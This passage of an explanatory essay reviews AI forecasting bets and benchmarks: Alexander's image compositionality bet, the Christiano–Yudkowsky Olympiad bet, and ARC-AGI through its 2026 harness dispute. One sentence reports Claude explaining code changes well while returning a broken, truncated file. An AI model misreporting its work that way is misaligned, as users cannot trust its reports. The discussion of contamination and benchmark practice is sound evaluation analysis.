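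Google didn't let Imagen draw people, so Alexander replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer, reasoning that the model would have drawn a human farmer equally well.

Many readers objected that the pictures weren't right. Edwin Chen of Surge AI asked his professional evaluators to grade them, and they passed only the cat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe. The robot wasn't much of a farmer or in much of a cathedral, and its basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait until June 2025. The grades over the three years were:

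| Date | Model | Grader | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | none |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | cat, llama, farmer |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Chen's evaluators | cat |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen | cat, farmer |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | cat, llama, farmer |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing | all five |

The models' failure in the January 2024 test, reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024), surprised many forecasters. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) had asked whether a model would win during 2023 to Chen's satisfaction, and 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%. Alexander reports a figure of 62% from prediction markets. DALL-E 3 came close. In one picture the fox wore lipstick, but the astronaut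 wasn't exactly holding the fox.

By December 2024, Alexander thought that Imagen 3 had met the terms of the bet. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, also found the model's pictures fairly convincing. But its author assumed that Chen was the official judge and worried that he might not find the basketball red enough. Alexander tried to contact Chen, got no answer and left the bet open.

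On 1 June 2025, a reader ran the prompts through GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. By Alexander's account, all five pictures were correct on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Some readers complained that the lines in the stained glass didn't join up, or that the man's factory looked more like a boiler room. Alexander needed three correct pictures, so he would have won even if Gwern had rejected those two.

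Vitor conceded in a comment on Astral Codex Ten. He said he had been too pessimistic, "but not by a lot", and that the examples had been a bit too easy. He also thought he would have won a two-year bet, which fits Chen's result from January 2024.

Vitor was more upset about September 2022, when Alexander declared victory without asking him and he woke up to hundreds of comments treating the bet as finished. Alexander later apologised to several well-known people but never to Vitor. Vitor also denied agreeing to the robots. Alexander wrote in a 2025 post that the two had agreed on them, but in his 2022 post he described the robots as a demand that was not in the original bet, which supports Vitor's account. GPT-4o could draw people, so the substitution didn't affect the final result.

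### Settling early, and who decides

The terms specified a test on one particular day, but Alexander treated that day as a deadline. If image models don't get worse, this makes no difference when a model clearly passes, because a clear pass in 2022 guarantees a pass in 2025. In borderline cases it favours the optimist, who can win early and gets another chance with each new model. The pessimist wins only if every verdict up to the last day goes his way. Alexander, the optimist, also chose the models, graded the pictures and announced the result to a large audience in 2022.

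The choice of grader made a big difference. Alexander and Chen's evaluators graded the same Imagen pictures and differed by two prompts. Under the stricter grading, models passed only one more prompt over the next 16 months. So people forecasting the 2023 result had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the models would get.

Alexander and Vitor had named Gwern as judge, but in 2022 the dispute went to Chen, who volunteered. Forecasters then wrote Chen's name into their questions. When the closest case came up in December 2024, Chen couldn't be reached, and Alexander waited for the deadline instead of asking Gwern to rule. Alexander and Vitor could have avoided most of these problems by agreeing that an early win needed either the other person's consent or a ruling from Gwern. They could also have had Gwern grade a few practice pictures in 2022, which would have shown how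 clearly the llama's bell had to appear for a picture to count.

By June 2025 the strictness of the grader hardly mattered. A model that got 7% of images right would get all five scenes right at the first attempt about once in 600,000 tries. A model would need to get about 87% of such images right to have even odds of doing so. If the reader did report first attempts, GPT-4o was far above the pass mark, which is better evidence of progress than the win itself.

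### Did size fix the problem?

The result refutes the prediction Vitor bet on. It may not confirm Alexander's original argument, because the bet allowed models built in any way.

DALL-E 2 and most of its rivals use diffusion, which starts from random noise and cleans it up step by step to form a picture. Readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that GPT-4o was believed to work differently, producing an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text. OpenAI hadn't explained the system in detail. If the readers were right, the big improvement in 2025 may have come from a change of design as much as from an increase in size.

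Some of Alexander's opponents had argued that the problem would need a new paradigm beyond language models. GPT-4o is evidence against this, since it seems to have succeeded by tying image generation more closely to a language model. But to test whether size alone would fix the failures, the bet should have covered several sizes of the same model.

### Did the model understand, or had it seen the questions?

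In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but objected to the opening sentence of Alexander's 2025 post, which described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". In 2022, Alexander had more carefully said that he didn't want to claim Imagen had fully mastered it. Marcus called the new post a motte and bailey, an argument in which someone proves a modest claim and then acts as if they had proved a much bolder one. He argued that success on five prompts doesn't establish a general ability.

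He also suspected contamination, because the prompts had been public for three years. They could have entered the training data, and a developer who knew about them could have made extra training pictures of similar scenes. He had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he thought such models could memorise the answer to any specific known problem.

New prompts of similar difficulty can test whether GPT-4o had simply memorised the bet's five scenes, and several people tried some. One reader asked for a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and called the result "soundly convincing". Another got an elephant with mascara in a waiting room, holding a football above its head and talking to a pirate. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and the picture was correct. These trials were informal, and people are more likely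 to post successes than failures, but the results still make simple memorisation unlikely.

Marcus argued that GPT-4o did well on prompts people had already discussed and less well on new ones. But the new prompts it failed were also much harder than the five in the bet, so it's unclear whether novelty or difficulty caused the failures. In one, he asked for a row of five figures on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor with a bicycle that had no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. GPT-4o also misdescribed its mistakes. Marcus found other failures when he asked it to label the parts of objects.

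Alexander gave his own example of a prompt that GPT-4o got wrong. He asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under one arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about his bet, and with a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth. GPT-4o put the raven almost an arm's length from the fox's neck. One reader reported that Flux, an older diffusion model, drew this scene perfectly on the first attempt, but another found that Flux failed nearly all of the original five prompts. With so few attempts, it is hard to say which model was better.

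Some of the failures may have little to do with composition. GPT-4o drew clocks showing ten past ten whatever time people asked for, presumably because most photographs of clocks show roughly that time. A reader then asked for code that would draw a watch showing 3:20. The result was wrong, but it no longer showed ten past ten, and the reader took this as a sign that the model had understood the request but struggled to draw it. The same may apply to Marcus's two-armed man. But a tendency to draw the usual picture would also explain why DALL-E 2 put lipstick on the astronaut, which everyone had counted as a failure of compositionality.

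In reply to Marcus's general point, Alexander argued that no sharp line separates matching patterns from real understanding. Models match progressively deeper patterns, and when those are as deep as the ones humans can match, people call it real understanding. He said this wasn't quite right, because humans are still much better at a certain kind of mental agency, but he considered that a difference of degree. He thought the fox picture failed because the model was doing something like holding a long request in working memory after hearing it once, which people also do badly. He expected models to overcome this by drawing part of a picture, checking the request and continuing, though he admitted that he couldn't prove it.

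Vitor rejected the idea that models are just "stochastic parrots", systems that string together statistically likely words, but he still saw compositionality as one of their main weaknesses. In his new example, he had asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to add a small feature to a script. Claude explained its changes well but returned a file that was about half the original length and didn't run. He expected developers to train away each such failure by hand and then find the same kind of problem elsewhere.

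Alexander and Vitor both expect models to keep passing tests like the five pictures, so another such test wouldn't settle their dispute. A better test would use prompts the developers couldn't have prepared for. Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, used a broader set of 17 requests that he had first given to DALL-E 2 in 2022, and gave GPT-4o three chances at each. Repeating requests makes it easy to compare models, but it doesn't rule out the contamination that Marcus worries about. One of Alexander's readers suggested writing ten prompts in advance, publishing five chosen at random and leaving the rest with the judge. If a model then did much better on the public five, memorisation would be the likely reason. The test could also get harder in steps, with more objects and relations in each prompt. Vitor's view suggests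 that accuracy should collapse at some modest number and stay low in later models, whereas Alexander's suggests that the collapse should come at a higher number with each generation.

Marcus ended by offering another bet. He had found half a dozen clear failures of GPT-4o in less than an hour, and he predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This test is harder for the models because an opponent can search for their weak points, and it needs a definition of "easy". A usable version might give Marcus one hour with the best model available then and require him to find six failures. A judge would have to accept each one, after first confirming that a competent illustrator could draw the scene.

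## The bet on a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

Alexander and Vitor bet on something close to what they were arguing about, but Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky could hardly find a near-term event on which they disagreed. Their argument was about the whole course of AI progress, up to and beyond the point where machines surpass people. They ended up betting on a mathematics contest for school pupils. Yudkowsky won in July 2025, but the result did little to settle the larger dispute.

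Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, and Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, work on the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. In late 2021 they held a series of written conversations about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes Christiano as expecting continuous progress and Yudkowsky as expecting a phase transition at around human level. If Christiano is right, weaker systems should visibly change the economy before the most powerful ones arrive, whereas Yudkowsky's view implies there may be little warning. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Yudkowsky had a similar debate in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected an AI revolution as gradual as the Agricultural or Industrial one.

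### The search for something to bet on

Yudkowsky proposed several events that he thought more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model, or the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he thought the $10 trillion model would come only after people had already confronted the danger from AI. He was happy to bet on the economy doubling, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only once the end of the world looked too close for the doubling to happen first. Christiano called this "kind of unsatisfying".

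They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction too. Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that they found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky thought it was easier to predict where AI progress would end up than how it would get there, so he had few confident predictions about the next few years.

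The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) came up because AI researchers had already proposed a "grand challenge" of building a system that wins gold there. On each of two days, contestants get four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a total of 42, and roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold. When someone mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about an 8% chance of the challenge being met by 2025, Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano, who had competed at the Olympiad in 2008, first thought that meeting it by 2025 was infeasible. He then looked up old problems and medal cutoffs and settled on 8%.

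### The terms

Yudkowsky would win the bet if an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad could win gold at that Olympiad within the contest's time limits. The grand challenge also required developers to publish the system's code before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky objected that this requirement could make the prediction fail even if the ability existed, and the bet left the requirement out. He and Christiano staked no money, only what Christiano called "epistemic credit".

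Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, normally the sixth. Yudkowsky never gave a number for this. Christiano was more confident in this prediction than in the one about gold, because a machine could win gold through a lucky choice of problems. One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, pointed to 2015. That year's five easiest problems included two in geometry that a program could solve by laborious algebra, and two equation problems of types that suit machines. A specialised program might have scored 35 points without being able to do the ad hoc combinatorics in problem 6.

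The wording was loose in places. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, Christiano of a system built before the contest. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions, traders argued over whether a 2025 model could win by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano eventually answered in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. Another copy of the market page contains his detailed rules, written before that contest:

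- The system had to exist by 15 July 2025, and nobody could adjust it after seeing the problems.
- Only complete solutions counted, with no partial credit.
- Proofs could be in ordinary mathematical prose or in a formal language that a computer can check.
- The system had four and a half hours for each day's problems. It could generate many candidate proofs but had to choose one to submit, and a company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best.
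- A company could grade its own system if the grading looked defensible.

These rules settled most of what people could have fought over, though they came more than three years after the probabilities.

### What the bet could show

Gold was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so it would have a likelihood ratio of 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Forecasters often convert such ratios into bits by taking the logarithm to base 2, because they can then add up the bits from independent bets:

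gold: log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

no gold: log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano

An onlooker who initially trusted the two forecasters equally would give Yudkowsky's forecast 67% of the weight after a gold medal. After four contests without one, the onlooker would give Christiano's forecast only 52%.

Yudkowsky stood to gain more than he could lose, but even he thought he would probably lose the bet. If his 16% was right, he had a 16% chance of gaining 1 bit and an 84% chance of losing 0.13 bits, for an average gain of 0.05 bits. If Christiano's 8% was right, Christiano would gain an average of 0.04 bits. Whoever was right would need 20 to 25 independent bets like this to gain one bit on average.

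Christiano saw the problem and invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability, which would earn him more credit if he won. A commenter volunteered 30% as his own estimate. With Christiano staying at 8%, the stakes would have been:

| Yudkowsky's forecast | Bits for Yudkowsky if gold | Bits for Christiano if no gold | Yudkowsky's average gain if his forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
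| 30% | 1.9 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Yudkowsky stayed at 16%, and Christiano took that as his final figure.

All these bits concern who was better at forecasting a mathematics contest. Christiano connected the contest to the larger dispute by saying in advance what a gold would imply about takeoff. He wrote that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%. If he gave gold an 8% chance, to be consistent he had to lower his hard-takeoff probability to about 28% after a contest in which no AI won gold, since 0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 28% is about 30%.

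A move from 30% to 50% implies that Christiano thought gold was more than twice as likely in a world headed for a hard takeoff as in one that wasn't. Yet in the same post he called the bet mostly a "brute test" of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. It also couldn't test anyone's skill at extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He also said he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems.

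### One silver and two golds

Google DeepMind came close to gold in 2024, when its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and *AI achieves silver medal standard* reports that the systems took up to three days on some of them. The result didn't count as a win for Yudkowsky. Christiano had given silver or bronze perhaps a 20% chance and had said that neither would change his mind.

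In July 2025, two companies reported gold-medal scores. OpenAI was first. According to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, its experimental language model solved five problems for 35 points in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Three former Olympiad medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, announced the same score on the same five problems for a version of Google's Gemini. It also worked in ordinary language within the time limit, but its developers had given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and general hints on Olympiad mathematics.

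The Olympiad's own coordinators graded Gemini's proofs, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. They did not grade OpenAI's because, The Independent reported, OpenAI had not officially entered. Even for Gemini, the organisers vouched only for the proofs. Dolinar said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that they could not validate the methods, including how much computation a company had used or whether people had helped.

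The mathematician Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, pointed out that a team of students who might not reliably win bronze could reach gold if their leader gave them days per problem, rewrote the questions, or submitted only the best of six answers. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company hadn't disclosed before the contest. Christiano's rules covered some of Tao's examples, such as extra time and picking the best of many full attempts. They put no limit on computing power and relied on the companies to describe their own systems honestly.

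Under those rules, either score was enough for Yudkowsky to win the bet. The cutoff for gold in 2025 was 35 points, exactly the score for five complete solutions. Christiano's second prediction held because neither system solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem that was the hardest under his procedure.

### How people interpreted the golds

A reader's comment under Christiano's post reports that the Manifold market resolved to yes and that Christiano confirmed this. Before the contest, Christiano had written that he made most of his move from "out of reach" to 8% within a week in 2021, after looking at old problems and without new evidence about AI. He blamed his early error on a tendency to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, and thought that this and a wish to stay consistent had kept his final number too low. He also said that public progress in AI mathematics had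 been near the 90th percentile of what he'd expected.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) that the outcome was not "super clear cut", since Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He still found the gold medals alarming because both companies said they had used fairly general language models. He also noted that many people now put the probability of transformative AI by 2040 far above 40%. Anyone applying Christiano's update in 2025 would have started from a very different estimate than Christiano did in 2022.

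The result surprised traders on Manifold, where the price had fallen from around 85% earlier in the year to about 40% shortly before OpenAI's announcement. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result wasn't much of a jump in capability. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems. He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and problem 6 at 50. Only one earlier Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. An earlier version of Gemini Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, an ordinary released model, could sometimes solve the hardest of the five when it generated many answers and chose among them. Epoch AI saw real progress in reliability, because the new systems had one submission per problem and left no logical gaps in five proofs.

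### Why the larger dispute survived

Whether AI mathematics jumped between 2024 and 2025 depends on the measure. Google DeepMind's score rose by 7 points, the value of one problem, which was enough to move it from silver to gold. The hardest problem its systems solved in 2025 was easier than the hardest in 2024, when AlphaProof solved one with a difficulty rating of 40. The systems took hours instead of days and no longer needed a human translator. Someone who thinks progress is continuous could cite the score, while someone who thinks it jumps could cite the time. The medal supports neither view, because it reduces the score to a yes or no, much as exact-match grading does.

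The bet was also about when an ability would arrive, while the dispute was about the path to it. Steep but steady progress could have produced a gold by 2025. A sudden takeoff could still have been coming even if there was no gold by then, because Yudkowsky expected the transition later, near general human-level ability. And if theorem proving had advanced suddenly, Christiano could have explained this by the lack of earlier investment, as he said in advance. Yudkowsky got his number by doubling a public forecast and Christiano got his by looking through old problem sets, so neither number came from a theory of takeoff. After the result, a reader who had followed the bet admitted having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

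The rejected bet on economic growth was closer to what the two men disagreed about, but it might not have paid out until shortly before the event they both feared. A more practical test would have compared new models' scores every year on dozens of tasks in heavily funded fields such as programming. Each man would have forecast the average gain and the chance of a leap several times larger than usual. Many leaps would have counted against Christiano even if the average gain matched his forecast. A lack of leaps would have counted against Yudkowsky only if he had been willing to predict them before the final transition, and he gave little sign of that during the search for a bet.

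## ARC-AGI, a test published by a sceptic in advance

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, started with a theory of intelligence and based a test on it, unlike the two men in the Olympiad bet. He thought the AI techniques of the day couldn't pass the test, and he published it for anyone to try.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a familiar task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data, or by writing enough human knowledge into the program. The resulting system can be very good at one task and useless at everything else. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and could probably learn other things too. We can't infer the same about a chess program. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge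 into skill at tasks it hasn't seen before. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

### The puzzles

The test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later called ARC-AGI-1, a set of 1,000 mostly handmade puzzles. Each puzzle consists of grids of up to 30 by 30 squares, in up to ten colours. The solver sees about three pairs of "before" and "after" grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new "before" grid.

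In one puzzle, a diagonal line in the first grid grows until it meets a red obstacle and then bounces off. Nobody tells the solver that lines can grow or bounce. The solver has to draw the whole answer grid, including choosing its height and width, and gets three tries. As with exact-match scoring in arithmetic, one wrong square makes the whole answer wrong.

The puzzles involve no language or facts about the world. Chollet tried to use only what people know from birth or soon after: that objects persist, that things can pursue goals, how to count to about ten, and simple geometry such as symmetry and being inside something. Every puzzle was unique, and he kept 200 of them private, so a developer could not write the solutions into a program.

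In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach ARC. Deep learning usually needs many examples, and an ARC puzzle has three. He did not single out language models then, but in December 2024 he explained why they had failed. He thinks of a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human text, from which the prompt retrieves one. This works if the store contains a suitable program, but an unfamiliar puzzle requires the model to combine several programs into a new one, which he believed ordinary language models couldn't do.

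Unlike the bets, this test had no opponent who had agreed to it. Chollet had fixed the puzzles and the scoring, but he gave no date, pass mark or probability. He did suggest that a system that solved ARC as well as people do could learn from a handful of demonstrations to do a wide range of tasks that normally require human intelligence. He called this highly speculative and said it might prove wrong, especially if ARC turned out to have "unintelligent shortcuts".

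### Low scores for years, then o3

Language models did as badly as Chollet expected. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024.

Other methods did better. The winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the third version of the test. The program tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Chollet later estimated that this kind of brute-force search, which requires very little intelligence, could solve up to half the puzzles. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize to run a contest with more than $1 million in prizes. One approach reached 53.5% by giving a model extra training on the examples in each puzzle before it answered.

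That December, OpenAI let the foundation test a preview of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Chollet reported the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not seen, o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. At the prices the foundation later used to revise its estimates, the first run cost about $26 per puzzle and the second about $4,560. The foundation had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

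OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The original rules allowed this, since Chollet had assumed in 2019 that test-takers would have the whole training set. But the foundation had not tested a version without this training, so it couldn't say how much the training had helped. OpenAI also confirmed in April 2025 that the o3 it was releasing to the public differed from the version the foundation had tested.

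Chollet called o3's result surprising and "a genuine breakthrough". He denied that o3 had merely applied brute force, and conceded that it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He thought everyone would have to update their intuitions about what AI could do.

He did not concede that o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which his foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Even with the larger budget, o3 failed about 9% of the public puzzles, which people found straightforward. He also predicted that a planned second version of the test might bring o3's score below 30%, while a smart person with no training would still get over 95%.

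Chollet argued that nobody could have got o3's scores by training a bigger GPT-4, so he did not accept that they vindicated scaling. He thought o3 worked by searching through many possible chains of reasoning for one that solved the puzzle. This resembled the program search he had long recommended, although he admitted that he was speculating.

Chollet could interpret o3's pass as support for his theory. Someone who had always believed in language models could also see it as support for their own view, because o3 was built on one. Chollet's 2019 prediction was about existing techniques, and he had not said whether a language model trained to reason at length would count as a new one. Later results give his distinction some support. According to his foundation, the newest language models without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after several more years of growth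 in size and training data.

### Practising for a test that nobody should be able to practise for

By the time of the o3 result, ARC-AGI-1 was already close to the end of its usefulness, because a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could solve 81% of the private puzzles. The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with the same kind of grids but rules that take several steps to work out. It tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, who needed about 300 seconds for an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first version.

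The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. A team from NVIDIA built it by training a small model on artificially generated puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5, then the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025).

These scores are harder to interpret than the early ones. In 2019, Chollet said that a good intelligence test should be impossible to practise for, and that its designers should avoid tasks for which anyone can generate new data at will. Reasoning models made this hard to guarantee. A developer can now ask a model to invent puzzles in the style of ARC, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most private puzzles will resemble something the model has practised on.

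The foundation believes that something like this happened with both versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its main evidence is a piece of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files represent colours as numbers, and the model correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the foundation's prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how many points the model gained from them.

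*PotARCin* (2026) changes the questions in ARC-AGI-1 to test whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related cases. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of deciding whether a system is AGI, raises the broader worry that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. Chollet listed this problem himself in 2019, writing that nobody had yet established whether ARC scores predicted performance at anything else.

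### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experimenting what the keys do and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so fast reflexes don't help.

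To make practice less useful, the foundation published only 25 easy games as a demonstration. The other 110 are private and deliberately different from the public ones. The foundation uses half of the private games for its contest and half to test commercial models. Keeping them private prevents developers from training on the answers, but not from training on thousands of games of the same general kind.

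The score depends on how many moves a player needs, because the foundation treats moves as a measure of how much experience the player had to gather. For each completed level:

score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

If the human baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The foundation stops the attempt at around that point. Later levels count for more, and a model gets only a small bonus for beating the human baseline.

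For the human baseline, 486 members of the public came to a test centre in San Francisco and tried 414 candidate games, with ten people on each game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. When it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one, and a typical person might well fail several. The human move count for a level is roughly the median among only the people who completed it.

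At release, the best commercial model was Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%.

### One model, two scores

The foundation had decided in advance that its official leaderboard would not use a harness. A model would get a short prompt telling it to win the game, see its own earlier replies, and have no tools. The foundation had a good reason for this. It had hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. Without a harness, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on two of these games. With one of the harnesses, it scored 97.1% on a variant of the first and still 0% on the second. The harness apparently contained the researchers' own understanding of the games, and it helped only where a new game happened to suit it.

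OpenAI objected to the official setup in July 2026. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the model could finish Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to how the official software handled memory. After every move, the software discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters.

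OpenAI changed two settings so that the system kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised older material instead of deleting it, a feature called compaction. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that its own products use these settings, so a test without them measures a system that few people use.

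On 3 September, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published results under both conditions. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes forward, but it has to decide what to write in them. The Provider Adapter harness adds the memory features designed by the model's own developer, which for Astra means preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

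| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's memory features made more difference than any amount of extra reasoning, but it is less clear why they helped. The Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by more than 60 points even with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Compaction may account for much of the gain, or the setting may not switch off reasoning completely.

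The two headline figures are for different systems. Astra scored 62.7% when it had to manage its own notes, under the same conditions as every other company's model, and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory software. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls this software proprietary and inaccessible to rivals, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it uses documented features which any developer can call. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a rival laboratory presumably can't attach the software to its own model, while a customer who builds on Astra can switch it on.

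Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW admits its own launch coverage did, but Astra's score used the memory features and Sol's used the Standard harness. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. With the memory features, the nearest available comparison is Sol's 38.3% against Astra's 99.9%, though Sol's score came from OpenAI's own test on the easier public games. Astra does far better than its predecessor either way, so the harness dispute matters much less for judging progress between models than for judging how close Astra comes to people.

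#### Should the model have to supply its own memory?

The choice of harness is difficult on that question. The human testers had no notepad or code, but they remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. A model under the Standard harness is more like a player who forgets everything after each move and has to continue from notes. This suggests that the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison.

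The foundation could answer that deciding what to remember is part of the test, so software that manages the memory does part of the task for the model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on the previous contest, listed memory among the new abilities that ARC-AGI-3 would require. But the paper that introduced the games doesn't include memory among its four abilities, which are exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. The foundation says only that a future AGI should be able to succeed under the Standard conditions.

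According to the website Noqta, Chollet would now prohibit harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" and permit general-purpose settings available to all users. This distinction deals with the problem the foundation found before launch, because OpenAI's memory features contain no strategy for these games. The foundation now reports both kinds of score and labels them clearly. This is more informative than the original rule, but the foundation changed the rule after a developer had complained about a low score.

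Astra's lower score, 62.7%, reflects how many moves it used, not just how many games it solved. A model that finished every level with 26% more moves than the baseline would score about the same. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The estimate comes from an interested party and covers an easier set of games, but it suggests that Astra may have beaten the average tester even with the Standard harness.

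With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This surprised the foundation, which had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they solved. It now thinks the pattern is closer to all or nothing, with frontier models playing about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

Astra is efficient in the number of moves it makes, but it costs far more per game than the human testers did. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, and the run that scored 62.7% cost about $475 per game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

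No later model had beaten Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness by early October 2026. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which otherwise scores 30.2%, cleared every level using a harness Nvidia built, so Astra is not the only model that can finish the games with enough help.

### Does each new version move the target?

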